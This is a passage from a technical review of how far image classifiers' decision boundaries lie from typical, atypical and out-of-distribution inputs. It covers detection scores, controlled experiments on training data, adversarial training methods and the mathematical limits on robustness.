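However, a minimal perturbation depends only on the nearest plane, while the first row averages over 999 planes. Liu and Qin found that detection worked worst with the nearest plane alone and improved as they included more. Demirel, Fumero and Locatello found the same in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Relative Angles* (2024), using a related score, the angle at μ between z and its projection onto a plane. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, ordinary images had the higher score in 94% of pairs when the score was the largest angle over all classes, but in 81% when it was the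 smallest. The difference for the nearest plane is still in the expected direction, but detector results somewhat exaggerate it.

Liu and Qin also proved that, at equal distance from the mean, in-distribution feature vectors are on average farther from the decision boundary than out-of-distribution ones. They assume that each class forms a round Gaussian cloud, and count a feature vector as in-distribution if it lies within two standard deviations of a class mean. But a ResNet-18's feature vectors have 512 dimensions, and nearly all samples from such a cloud would lie about 22 standard deviations from its centre, so the region the proof covers contains almost no ordinary images.

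### How much the two groups overlap

Detection studies usually set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of ordinary images, and report the share of out-of-distribution images that it also accepts. A detector that scored images at random would accept about 95% of both. In 2024, fDBD accepted an average of 31% of out-of-distribution images on the CIFAR-10 benchmark and 51% on the ImageNet benchmark. A detector that used the probability of the top class as its score accepted 61% and 67%, and one that compared each image with its nearest neighbours among the training features accepted 34% and 54%. Training the networks with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space, reduced fDBD's figures to 12% and 33%.

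These results were among the best of their time, but Demirel and colleagues soon improved on them. They showed that fDBD's ratio for a single class equals sin θ / sin α, where θ is the angle at μ and α is the angle at the projection of z onto the plane. Since sin α was about the same for ordinary and out-of-distribution images, they dropped it and used θ alone. Across nine ImageNet models, their score accepted an average of 38% of out-of-distribution images, compared with 44% for fDBD.

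An acceptance rate of 51% means that about half of the out-of-distribution images were farther from the decision boundary than the closest 5% of ordinary images. The two groups' average distances differ clearly, but a single image's distance is weak evidence of where the image came from.

In a smaller test, Demirel and colleagues trained LeNet-5, a small network, on MNIST digits. They measured and reported the distance to the decision boundary for digits and for Fashion-MNIST clothing images.

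| Images | Mean distance | Standard deviation | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (ordinary) | 5.86 | 0.62 | 2.69 | 7.49 |
| Fashion-MNIST (out-of-distribution) | 4.77 | 0.82 | 1.99 | 6.66 |

They do not specify whether these are distances to the nearest plane or averages over classes. The distances are presumably in feature space, since ℓ2 pixel distances found by attacks on MNIST networks are typically about 1.5.

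The means differ by 1.09, but the ranges overlap from 2.69 to 6.66. If both groups followed normal distributions, a random digit would be farther from the boundary than a random piece of clothing about 86% of the time. A threshold that accepted 95% of the digits would also accept about 47% of the clothing, even though digits and clothing look very different.

The closest digit is 2.69 from the boundary, five standard deviations below the digits' mean, which would almost never happen if the distances were normally distributed. It is probably closer to the boundary than 99% of the clothing images. So a few digits, quite possibly atypical or badly written ones, are more vulnerable to small perturbations than nearly all the images from outside the training distribution.

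### New classes that resemble the old ones

The sources in these tests are mostly easy to tell from the training data. Demirel and colleagues also tried two harder collections, NINCO and SSB-Hard, whose images belong to new classes that resemble ImageNet's. With a ResNet-50, their score accepted 68% of the NINCO images and 86% of the SSB-Hard images, compared with 44% for the usual sources. The SSB-Hard classes are therefore almost as far from the boundary as the known ones. This makes sense if, say, the network classifies an unfamiliar breed of dog as a good example of a familiar one.

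*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a larger comparison. They tested 22 scores on VGG-13, a convolutional network they trained in three ways, and on a fine-tuned vision transformer. The training data came from four collections of small images. They sorted the out-of-distribution datasets into near, middle and far, using distances computed by CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, and then looked for the scores that were statistically tied for first place.

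On VGG-13, simple scores computed from the logits did best for near datasets, and fDBD was among the best only for middle and far ones. On the transformer, the best scores for middle and far datasets mostly measured the error in reconstructing an image's feature vector from the main directions of variation in the training features.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier link this difference to neural collapse, the tendency of training to cluster each class's features tightly around their mean and align the weight vectors with those means. Scores based on boundaries or class prototypes did better on networks with more collapse, and VGG-13 had far more of it than the transformers. They report a correlation and don't claim that it is causal.

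Boundary distance can also fail because moving z parallel to all the separating planes changes none of the distances D, however unusual the resulting vector is. Reconstruction scores can detect such a change. Out-of-distribution inputs could therefore be somewhat closer to the boundary even if fDBD ranks low, because other scores may pick up larger differences.

The comparison also left out ordinary images that the network misclassified. This is sensible when evaluating a detector, because flagging ordinary mistakes should not count as a success. But misclassified images are often close to the boundary, so leaving them out probably makes ordinary images look farther from it as a group.

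Changes in an image's appearance affect fDBD scores less than new classes do. When Liu and Qin added light noise, blur and similar distortions to the ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the share of pairs that fDBD ordered correctly fell from 94% to 91%. Distorted images of known classes apparently score a little lower than clean ones, but still well above most images from other sources.

*From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) extends fDBD to language models by treating each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) as a class. Feature vectors from hallucinated answers (fluent but false ones) lay closer to the decision boundaries. Since a model can hallucinate in reply to an ordinary question, this result links short distances to the model's uncertainty more than to unusual inputs.

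### Making outliers by crossing the boundary

Liao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BOOD*, used the boundary to create outliers for training a detector. Their method works in a feature space that matches the input of an image generator:

1. Push each training image's feature vector in small gradient steps until the classifier's answer is no longer the image's label, and count the steps.
2. Select the vectors that needed the fewest steps.
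3. Push these across the boundary, and then a few steps farther.
4. Turn the results into pictures with a diffusion model, and train the network to treat them as out-of-distribution.

The step count is a rough measure of distance, like the one Stock and Cisse used for ImageNet photographs. It also uses the recorded label, so mislabelled images can count among the nearest.

On CIFAR-100, the detector accepted 11% of out-of-distribution images, compared with 40% for DreamOOD, an earlier method that generates images from low-density parts of the same kind of feature space. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the rate improved only from 39% to 35%, and the result got slightly worse for one of the four sources.

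The CIFAR-100 result suggests that images from just across a boundary can be better for training than images from low-density regions. It can't show that natural outliers lie near the boundary, because Liao and colleagues chose their outliers for being near it.

### Feature distance and pixel distance

An adversarial perturbation is measured in pixel space, while D, the distance from the feature vector to the nearest decision boundary, is measured in feature space. To change the predicted class, a perturbation must move the feature vector by at least D. If the vector moves at most L units per unit of pixel change, the minimal perturbation has size at least D/L, but L can differ across the input space.

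The mean distance to the boundary in feature space is 5.86 for digits and 4.77 for clothing. Suppose that a unit of pixel change in the most effective direction moves the feature vector 4 units near a digit and 3 near a piece of clothing. The pixel distances are then about 5.86/4 = 1.47 for the digit and 4.77/3 = 1.59 for the clothing, so the clothing is now farther from the boundary. If no valid image produces the feature vector at the nearest point on the boundary, the pixel distance is larger still.

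*Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Chen, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence about pixel changes. The method changes each image in a few small steps chosen to lower the network's confidence, and uses the lowest confidence reached as the score. On CIFAR-10 networks, confidence fell more for out-of-distribution images than for in-distribution ones. For a network with standard training, the method reduced the share of CIFAR-100 images that the detector accepted as in-distribution from 53% to 38%, but raised the share of MNIST digits accepted from 24% to 29%.

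A larger drop in confidence suggests that the boundary is closer but doesn't prove it, because confidence also shifts more easily when the initial logit gap is small. The method's advantage shrank as the number of classes grew, because confidence on ordinary images became easier to disturb too. On ImageNet, the method brought little improvement.

A minimum-norm attack on the pixels would be a better test, but gradients may be less reliable for these inputs. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) describes this problem in models built to have provably low confidence around out-of-distribution inputs. On MNIST, the outputs of these models were completely flat around most such inputs, so a gradient attack often got stuck.

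### Confident predictions on strange images

Average distances also hide the inputs that matter most for safety, which are strange images far from any boundary. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, July 2026) presents an attack that changes an image by at least a given amount while keeping the network's original answer. On CIFAR-10, the attack changed images by an ℓ2 distance of about 16, more than a hundred times a typical minimal perturbation, and a ResNet-18 still gave the original label with nearly 100% confidence. In a pilot study, five people recognised only 8% of the most heavily altered images and mostly answered that they could not tell.

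Detectors that rely on confidence or logits flagged none of these images. A detector that measures how far the feature vector is from the class means flagged all of them on the ResNet-18, but only 43% to 50% on a small vision transformer. When Borji added this feature distance to the attack's objective, the detection rate on the ResNet-18 fell from 100% to 0%, although the images were still about 12 units from the originals in pixel space. An image can therefore be very far from any natural photograph in pixel space but look ordinary in feature space.

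These images show that a network can make confident predictions on unrecognisable inputs, but not how common such predictions are, because the attack constructed the images for one particular network. Borji also did not measure the images' distance to the boundary, and high confidence doesn't guarantee that this distance is large.

### When no class is correct

An image of a shirt has no correct class for a digit classifier, so a perturbation that changes the prediction only replaces one wrong answer with another. The average minimal perturbation size over a mix of shirts and digits is therefore hard to interpret.

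When a system has a detector for out-of-distribution inputs, the harmful change is one that makes the detector accept such an input. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020) therefore describes attacks on the detector rather than the classifier. These attacks raise the network's confidence on out-of-distribution inputs and push its output towards equal probabilities for all classes on ordinary ones. *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024), a survey, likewise defines detection as robust if no perturbation within a given size limit changes the detector's decision.

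Distance to the detector's threshold can rank inputs in the opposite order from distance to the class boundary. Suppose a detector accepts any image that a digit classifier labels with at least 95% confidence. An image of a shirt that the classifier rates as equally likely to be a 3 or an 8 lies on the class boundary, but an attacker would have to raise the classifier's confidence substantially for the detector to accept it. Another shirt image, labeled as an 8 with 99% confidence, may be far from the class boundary, yet the detector accepts it without any perturbation.

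## Controlled experiments on data and training

In a controlled experiment, researchers change one aspect of the data or the training and measure the effect on the distance to the decision boundary. Comparing digits with pictures of clothing can't show which difference affects that distance, because they differ in many ways. Rankings within one dataset have a similar problem, because the examples closest to the boundary are a mixture of atypical, ambiguous and mislabelled ones.

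### Two spheres without outliers

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (better known by its earlier title, *Adversarial Spheres*), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) used a dataset of points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. The classifier has to identify which sphere a point is on. The points are spread evenly over each sphere, so none is atypical or in a low-density region. None is ambiguous either, because the spheres don't touch.

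Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. They then searched for mistakes with PGD, moving each point back onto its own sphere after every step so that its correct class stayed the same. On the inner sphere, the mean distance to the nearest mistake they found was 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. The distance to the nearest mistake varied little from point to point. A classifier can therefore have mistakes close to typical points even if the data contain no outliers.

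The figure of 0.18 is a distance to a mistake on the sphere. It differs from the boundary distance because an ordinary minimal perturbation may leave the sphere. Even for a perfect classifier with its boundary halfway between the spheres, that perturbation would be only 0.15 long.

To see where the mistakes come from, Gilmer and colleagues trained a simpler network whose decision boundary is an ellipsoid,

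α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1,

where the z's are the coordinates of the point after a rotation. This network is perfect if every α lies between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. For a typical point on the inner sphere, each z² is about 1/500, so the sum is close to the average of the α's. If that average is 0.8, the network classifies the point correctly even if many single α's are too large or too small. But a point that lies exactly along an axis with α = 1.1 has a sum of 1.1, and the network puts it on the outer sphere.

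After the network had trained on a million examples, more than 300 of its 500 α's were outside the permitted range, yet its estimated error rate was at most about one in 100 billion. With unlimited training data the same network reached a perfect solution, so its architecture did not cause the errors. When Gilmer and colleagues started training from a perfect solution, however, errors appeared within 1,000 steps. Training minimizes the average loss, which kept falling while the worst-case loss rose.

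Across 60 networks of three designs, the average distance from an input to the nearest error was close to the maximum that the sphere's geometry allows for their error rate. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, this geometry alone is unlikely to explain practical adversarial examples, because real data may have much more structure than a uniform sphere.

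### Curves that cross themselves

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, wanted a dataset that people could understand and whose true boundary was known. Each 60 × 60 pixel image shows a single curve, and the task is to determine whether the curve crosses itself. A program draws each curve from 1,200 numbers and can redraw and correctly relabel it after any change to them. The images that the program can draw make up the data manifold. Nearly all small changes to the pixels produce images off this manifold, which no curve would produce.

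A ResNet-34 trained on 66 million images, each used only once, classified 98.75% of new images correctly. The training set was about 55 times the size of ImageNet.

To measure difficulty, Kindermans and Staats looked for the smallest change to the 1,200 numbers that changed the correct label. They followed the gradients of another network, trained on a different family of curves, so that errors of the network under test would be less likely to affect the search. The result is an upper bound on the distance to the true boundary. It measures how ambiguous an image is, not how rare it is, since a very odd curve can have an obvious crossing.

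Without any attack, the network's mistakes were mostly on ambiguous images. Of the images it misclassified, 53% were within 0.01875 of the true boundary, the shortest distance tested, compared with 6% of all images. The table shows the results under attack.

| Training | What the attack changes | Accuracy | Images on which it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | pixels, by 0.15 under ℓ2 | 12.9% | at all distances from the true boundary |
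| Standard | the curve's 1,200 numbers | 94.8% | closer to the true boundary than average |
| With random pixel noise | pixels, by 0.15 under ℓ2 | 92.8% | mostly close to the true boundary |

On the standard network, the pixel attack worked about as well on clear images as on ambiguous ones. Adding noise to the training images reduced the error rate under the same attack from 87% to 7%. The noise had a typical length of 4.8, 32 times that of the adversarial perturbation, so training covered the region around each image that the attack could reach. The attack on the curve's numbers had a similarly small effect, but its size is on a different scale, so the noise experiment is the better-controlled comparison.

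On the standard network, nearly all images were vulnerable, whether ambiguous or clear. Ambiguous images stood out only after noise training had protected most of the clear ones. Kindermans and Staats call the remaining errors excusable, and their printed examples do show crossings that are hard to spot. However, they judged this by eye and did not test how well other people classified the images. A few of the remaining errors were also on images relatively far from the true boundary.

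Noise training would probably help less on photographs. When Kindermans and Staats doubled the resolution and kept the allowed change per pixel the same, accuracy under attack with noise training fell from 92.8% to 88.5%. They also note that a similar approach had been much less effective on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where data are scarcer and labels are less certain.

### Moving test images away from the training data

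Adversarial training covers the surroundings of the training images, which leaves open how well it protects test images that are far from all of them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, measured how far a test image x is from the training data by

D(x) = average of ‖h(x) − h(xᵢ)‖ over the k nearest training images xᵢ,

where h(x) is the feature vector that a network computes for x. If k is 3 and the nearest training images are at distances 2, 3 and 4, then D is 3. They used feature space because distances between pixels reflect the similarity of two images poorly. They also tried estimating the density of the training data there, but this worked badly in hundreds of dimensions. The choice of k made little difference, and features from normally and adversarially trained networks gave similar results.

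On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network became less robust as D increased. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, most test images were close to the training data and the network was robust on them. This correlation has the same weakness as the rankings, because ambiguity could explain part of the trend. An image whose features lie between two classes is both far from its neighbours and close to the boundary.

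The experiment that followed avoids this problem because it compares each image with an altered copy of itself. Zhang and colleagues changed every pixel of a test image to

x′ = αx + β,

with α close to 1, β close to 0 and pixel values from −0.5 to 0.5. With α = 0.9 and β = 0, for example, black becomes a very dark grey (−0.45) and white becomes slightly duller (0.45). People can still read the digit without difficulty, and the networks' accuracy on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST hardly fell. Yet the Carlini–Wagner attack could now find small perturbations that changed the answer, despite the adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues call such inputs blind spots. They found very similar results for defences that come with a proof of robustness, because training optimises the proof only for the training images.

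The handwriting and the correct label are the same in both versions of a digit, so neither can explain the difference. Contrast could explain a little of it. For a linear classifier whose boundary passes through uniform mid-grey, multiplying every pixel by 0.9 brings each image 10% closer to the boundary, regardless of the training data.

These outliers look out-of-distribution, since MNIST has no digits with a grey background, but Zhang and colleagues count them as valid members of the true data distribution. The finding is about the protection that adversarial training adds. An ordinary network has little protection to lose, so its decision boundary may be about as close to one version of a digit as to the other. Zhang and colleagues also estimate that about half of the CIFAR-10 test images are already in blind spots. If so, being far from the training data is normal in CIFAR-10, and "outlier"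 is a misleading word for such images.

### How the boundary moves during training

In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) tested whether training pushes the decision boundary away from the data. They ran DeepFool on 1,000 training images and 1,000 test images after every epoch, or full pass through the training data. They reported results for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

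The average distance to the boundary jumped after the first epoch and then declined, and it kept declining late in training when the error rate had almost stopped changing. Training and test images were about equally far from the boundary throughout. Overfitting doesn't explain the decline well, because the distances fell while the test error was still improving.

Mickisch and colleagues then replaced half of each training batch with adversarial examples and kept the architecture and loss function unchanged. On Fashion-MNIST, the average distance to the boundary now fell only slightly. On MNIST, it rose a little and ended at nearly twice the level reached with standard training. The architecture could therefore keep the boundary farther away.

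Misclassified images were much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones. Mickisch and colleagues measured the distance to where the network's own prediction changes, so mistakes did not automatically get a distance of zero. They suggest that the loss penalises wrong answers and so pulls the boundary towards misclassified images. Once the boundary passes such an image, the network classifies it correctly, but the image is still close to the boundary. This would explain why some memorised examples are easy to perturb, since a network often gets them right only after many epochs. However, Mickisch and colleagues did not separate atypical images from ambiguous or mislabelled ones, any of which could be hard to learn.

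All the distances are upper bounds from a single attack that often overshoots. As the paper describes it, DeepFool used class probabilities, whose gradients shrink as a network becomes more confident. That would make later distances look too long, so the real decline may be steeper than measured. If the network was more confident about the images it classified correctly, this would also exaggerate their distances and the gap between them and misclassified images.

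### Training on typical or unusual examples

Training on outliers alone shows more directly how they affect the decision boundary. Carlini and colleagues sorted the training data by how well represented each example was and trained separate models on slices of 5,000 examples. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, models trained on the most typical slice had about twice the average ℓ∞ adversarial distance of models trained on the most unusual slice. They found no significant difference on MNIST, which they attribute to almost all MNIST examples being good ones.

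Models trained on 5,000 typical examples were only about as robust as a model trained on the whole dataset. Training mostly on outliers made models less robust, but the usual share of outliers in a large dataset may do little harm.

How the examples were sorted also affects what the slices isolate. The related accuracy experiments ranked them by adversarial distance, and if the robustness test did the same, its "outliers" were images close to an earlier model's boundary. A new model trained only on such images has to fit its boundary between examples of different classes that lie close together. In a one-dimensional problem with typical examples at −3 and 3 and borderline ones at −0.5 and 0.5, the ideal boundary is at 0 for either pair. But if the borderline examples include a few with wrong labels, the model has to add more boundaries around them, and these can pass close to ordinary inputs.

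The most unusual slices of Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 also contained many memorised exceptions, so the twofold difference in distance can't be attributed to rare but correctly labelled examples alone.

### Weighting examples by distance to the boundary

Adversarial training normally gives every training image equal weight. GAIRAT (geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training), a method from 2020, gives more weight to images near the decision boundary. It measures nearness by counting the PGD steps needed to change the network's prediction, much as Stock and Cisse did to find prototypes. An image gets a large weight if the prediction changes after one step and very little if it never changes. The reasoning was that a network has limited capacity, which should go to the images that need the most protection.

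GAIRAT appeared to make CIFAR-10 networks considerably more robust to PGD, but most or all of that advantage disappeared under stronger attacks, including AutoAttack. In 2021, other researchers showed that simply multiplying the network's logits by a constant before running PGD substantially lowered its accuracy. Multiplying the logits doesn't move the decision boundary, so the original figures must partly have reflected a weak attack. One possible reason GAIRAT fails against stronger attacks is that it gives images far from the boundary so little weight in training that the network becomes less robust on them.

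GAIRAT's step count also doesn't distinguish mislabelled images near the boundary from valid but unusual ones. GAIRAT gives both the same large weight, which may increase the influence of incorrect labels on the network.

### Removing or softening hard examples

In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach and reduced the influence of hard examples. They count an example as hard if the network often misclassifies it during training. Such examples can be atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled.

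A linear model shows why adversarial training gives hard examples more influence. With the usual loss, an example at a distance d on the correct side of the boundary affects the weights roughly in proportion to 1 − σ(d), where σ is the function that turns a logit gap into a probability. This factor is 0.38 for a hard example at d = 0.5 and 0.05 for an easy one at d = 3. An attack that moves both examples 0.4 towards the boundary raises the factors to 0.48 and 0.07, an increase of 0.10 for the hard example and 0.02 for the easy one.

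Lee and colleagues then removed 10,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images before adversarial training. They tested the networks with A³, a strong automated attack, with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Images removed | Accuracy without perturbation | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

Removing easy images lowered robustness and hardly affected ordinary accuracy, while removing the same number of hard images raised robustness but lowered ordinary accuracy. Since the effects on robustness were opposite, the result is not due to the smaller dataset.

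Training only on hard images made the contrast much larger. With standard training, 10,000 hard images gave an accuracy of 77.6%, close to the 78.5% from 10,000 easy ones. With adversarial training, the easy images gave 61.6% without perturbation and 39.6% under attack, while the hard ones gave 19.9% and 8.7%. The 8.7% is below the 10% expected from guessing. Hard images evidently contain patterns that are useful for classification, but few that remain useful under a perturbation of 8/255.

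Lee and colleagues conclude that adversarially trained networks learn hard examples mainly by memorising them. In one test, a network trained on the 5,000 hardest images reached up to 100% accuracy on them, while a network that had not seen them scored 0%. The 0% score is less surprising because they had chosen images that networks get wrong.

Removing examples requires a cut-off, and the best cut-off varies. On CIFAR-10, robustness improved until about 20% of the images were gone and then declined. Lee and colleagues therefore keep every example but make the target less certain for hard ones, a method they call difficulty proportional label smoothing. Normally the network has to give the correct class a probability of 1. Here the target is

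1 − (1 − λ)s,

where s is the example's difficulty from 0 to 1 and λ is the target for the hardest example. If λ is 0.8, an example of medium difficulty (s = 0.5) has a target of 0.9, and the remaining 0.1 is divided among the other classes.

The table compares the methods at three budgets. Each cell gives accuracy without perturbation, then accuracy under A³.

| Budget | Normal adversarial training | Hardest 10% removed | Smoothing by difficulty |
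|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 87.2%, 51.8% | 86.4%, 52.6% | 87.1%, 54.0% |
| 4/255 | 91.8%, 72.0% | 91.2%, 72.6% | 92.1%, 74.0% |
| 2/255 | 94.2%, 83.0% | 93.0%, 82.7% | 94.1%, 84.5% |

Removal helps less as the budget shrinks, and at 2/255 it slightly reduces robustness. Smoothing helps at all three budgets and leaves ordinary accuracy nearly unchanged. At 8/255, smoothing all examples equally with the same average target gave only 52.0% accuracy under attack, so most of the gain comes from adjusting each example's target to its difficulty.

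The choice of attack matters here, as it did for GAIRAT. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, smoothing by difficulty raised accuracy under PGD from 53% to 77%, but accuracy under A³ only from 35% to 42%. Most of the apparent improvement under PGD therefore arose because PGD is the weaker attack, though the seven-point gain under A³ is still substantial.

These figures show that hard training examples affect the robustness of the average test image. Because none of them measures distance for a particular kind of input, they don't establish that hard test images are closer to the boundary.

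### Pushing training images to the boundary

The experiments above suggest that a network often has to memorise hard examples, and rankings have linked memorisation to instability near the boundary. If being near the boundary caused memorisation, moving an ordinary training image there should raise its memorisation score. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi, 2025) tested this because some data markets might pay more for examples with high scores, which would give sellers a reason to inflate them.

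The experiments used DeepFool to push training images just across a trained network's decision boundary, kept the original labels and trained a new network on the altered data. Because the memorisation score needs many training runs, they used three substitutes that require less computation: how sharply the loss curves around an image, how slowly the network learns it, and how easily it can be identified as part of the training set. With 10 or 100 altered images and a ResNet-18, all three stayed almost unchanged, with differences from −0.03 to +0.01 across MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. Starting from images that the network was already unsure about raised the scores slightly more.

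Do and colleagues found a far greater effect when they treated each image as a matrix and replaced it with its pseudoinverse, a generalisation of the matrix inverse, which produces a structured but unnatural picture. With 10 such images, the score for slow learning rose by between 0.64 and 0.79. They also estimated the actual memorisation score from 100 training runs of a different convolutional network, VGG-11. This score rose by 0.62 on MNIST, 0.58 on SVHN and 0.43 on CIFAR-10.

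The DeepFool result makes sense if memorisation of an example depends on how many similar examples are in the dataset. A digit 7 with a faint perturbation still looks like thousands of other 7s. When the new network trains on those, its boundary may not pass where the old one did, and the altered image may be easy to classify again. A pseudoinverse image resembles almost nothing else in the dataset, so the network can learn its label only from that image.

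Being close to one network's boundary is thus not enough to make an example memorised. Do and colleagues did not measure how far the pseudoinverse images were from the boundary after training, so the experiment doesn't test whether memorised examples end up close to it.

Being out-of-distribution wasn't enough for a high score either. When Do and colleagues replaced 10 training images with pictures from another dataset, such as clothing among the MNIST digits, VGG-11's estimated memorisation score rose by only 0.02 to 0.08. However, they trained the network for only five or ten epochs, which may have been too few for it to memorise such pictures.

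### What removing outliers costs

In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Lee and colleagues, removing the 10,000 hardest images from the training data meant that the network withstood the attack on 156 more of every 10,000 test images, but misclassified 249 more when there was no attack. Whether removing them is worthwhile depends on how often one expects attacks and how serious ordinary mistakes are.

Carlini and colleagues found that when models were trained only on well-represented examples, almost all of the accuracy they lost was on outlier test examples. An outlier that a model misclassifies has a distance of zero under the true-label version of the problem. Removing outliers from the training data could therefore raise average robustness while making the model worse on the unusual inputs that the claim is about.

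The best choice of training examples can also depend on how many are kept. With few examples, Carlini and colleagues got better accuracy on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 by training on the most typical ones. Beyond roughly 10,000 examples for Fashion-MNIST and 20,000 for CIFAR-10, training on the least typical ones worked better. On MNIST, where the labels are cleaner, the least typical examples were better at every size, and training on 5,000 of them gave nearly 99% accuracy.

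Much of the conflict comes from treating rare and mislabelled examples alike, which Li and colleagues criticised in research on memorisation. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that many hard examples have useful labels. When they gave the 5,000 hardest images random labels, accuracy on unperturbed images fell, while accuracy under attack hardly changed. The fall would not have happened if the original labels had been uninformative.

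*It Is All About Data* lists wrong labels and low density as separate causes of poor robustness, and they call for different remedies. Correcting or deleting a mislabelled image does not reduce the training set's coverage. For rare but valid images, the survey's findings support adding real or generated examples, since robust models need more training data than models that are only accurate, and tend to do better where the data are dense. Softening the labels of hard examples is a compromise when nobody knows which labels are wrong.

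## Mathematical explanations of small distances and vulnerable outliers

In an ordinary image classifier, the decision boundary lies close to nearly every input, typical or not. Most of the mathematics concerns only why these distances are small. It can't explain why the boundary might lie even closer to outliers if the argument applies equally to all inputs.

### Many small changes that add up

The linear argument comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Suppose an attacker raises each pixel by ε where a linear classifier's weight is positive and lowers it by ε where the weight is negative. All the changes then push the score the same way. With n pixels and an average absolute weight of m, the score moves by εmn. For 784 pixels, weights of 0.1 or −0.1 and a change of 0.01 per pixel, that is 0.78. If the attacker picked the direction of each change at random, most of the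 effects would cancel, and the score would typically move by only 0.028, which is smaller by a factor of √784 = 28. The paper argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for small changes to add up in the same way.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the score itself also grows with the number of pixels, so the perturbation needn't become smaller relative to the image. They trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s on MNIST, first at the original size and then with the images enlarged to 200 × 200, which has about 51 times as many pixels. Both versions misclassified 2.7% of the digits. Fooling the classifier on 99% of the digits took a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones, a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

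They also constructed a task on which a linear classifier has no nearby boundary. The left half of each 100 × 100 image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learns to ignore the left half. The shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary turns the whole right half grey, at an ℓ2 distance of about 35.

So a large number of pixels is not enough by itself. Enlarging an image copies every useful pixel, so the evidence for the correct class grows as fast as the attacker's effect on the score. The linear argument still holds if the pixels' contributions to an ordinary image's score have mixed signs and largely cancel. The score then grows only as √n, where n is the number of pixels, while the attacker's effect for a fixed change per pixel still grows as n. With four times as many pixels, the score doubles and the attacker's effect quadruples,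 so half the change per pixel is enough.

### Random noise and worst-case noise

The same geometry explains why random noise is much less likely to change a classifier's output than a minimal perturbation of the same length. In d dimensions, a random vector's component along the boundary's normal is typically 1/√d of the vector's length. In 2015, Fawzi and colleagues proved that random noise must therefore be about √d times as long as the minimal perturbation to change a linear classifier's output with a given probability, up to a constant that depends on that probability.

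They tested this on 4s and 5s from MNIST, with every image scaled to length 1. For a linear classifier, the average minimal perturbation was 0.08, while random noise needed a length of 0.97 to change the answer 1% of the time. A normal variable exceeds 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time, so the geometry predicts a noise length of 28 × 0.08 / 2.33 = 0.96.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the result to curved boundaries. They measured curvature by the largest ball that fits on either side of the boundary and touches it at a given point. If the boundary is flat enough relative to the input's distance from it, the factor of √d still holds. They also considered an attacker limited to a random m-dimensional subspace, and showed that the smallest perturbation in the subspace is about √(d/m) times as long as the smallest overall. When m is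 a hundredth of d, the ratio should be about 10, and on VGG-19, a convolutional network for ImageNet, it averaged 10.4.

These results relate two distances without giving the size of either, but for linear classifiers the 2015 paper also bounds the minimal perturbation. If the two classes are equally common, the boundary passes through the origin, and the classifier makes no mistakes, then the average distance from an input to the boundary is at most half the distance between the class means. In the example with tiny images of one line, the means nearly coincide, so no accurate linear classifier can be robust. On the 2 × 2 images, a quadratic classifier that detects the line's direction has a boundary distance of 0.71, compared with 0.1 for the linear one.

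Fawzi and colleagues concluded that classifiers are fragile when they are too inflexible for the task. On the 4s and 5s, the average distance to the boundary rose from 0.08 for the linear classifier to 0.32 for one of the most flexible. Deep networks are hard to reconcile with this conclusion, because they are even more flexible and their boundaries are often very close. One possible reply is that a flexible classifier can have a distant boundary, but training may not produce one, as the MNIST results of Mickisch and colleagues showed.

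### Concentration of probability

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, derived a limit that applies to every classifier, flexible or not. It rests on an assumption about the data. A generator g turns a random vector z, with d independent standard normal coordinates, into an image. The generator is smooth, so moving z by a distance t moves the image by at most Lt. If no class has more than half of the probability, the share of images with a boundary distance of at most η is at least

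1 − √(π/2) · e^(−(η/L)²/2).

For η = 2L, this is 83%.

To see where such a limit comes from, suppose that L is 1 and that the classifier's answer depends only on the sign of the first coordinate of z. The distance from z to the boundary is then the absolute value of that coordinate, which is below 2 for 95% of vectors, whatever the dimension d. The length of z is about 10 for d = 100 and about 100 for d = 10,000, so the perturbation shrinks relative to the image as d grows. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, no other division into two equally likely classes puts more of the probability beyond a given distance from the boundary. With more than two equally likely classes, the distances are shorter.

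Fawzi and colleagues compared the limit with measured distances, using a generator with d = 100. Each figure in the table is the distance that a quarter of the images fall below, given as a share of the average image length. In the third column, the perturbed image must be one the generator can produce.

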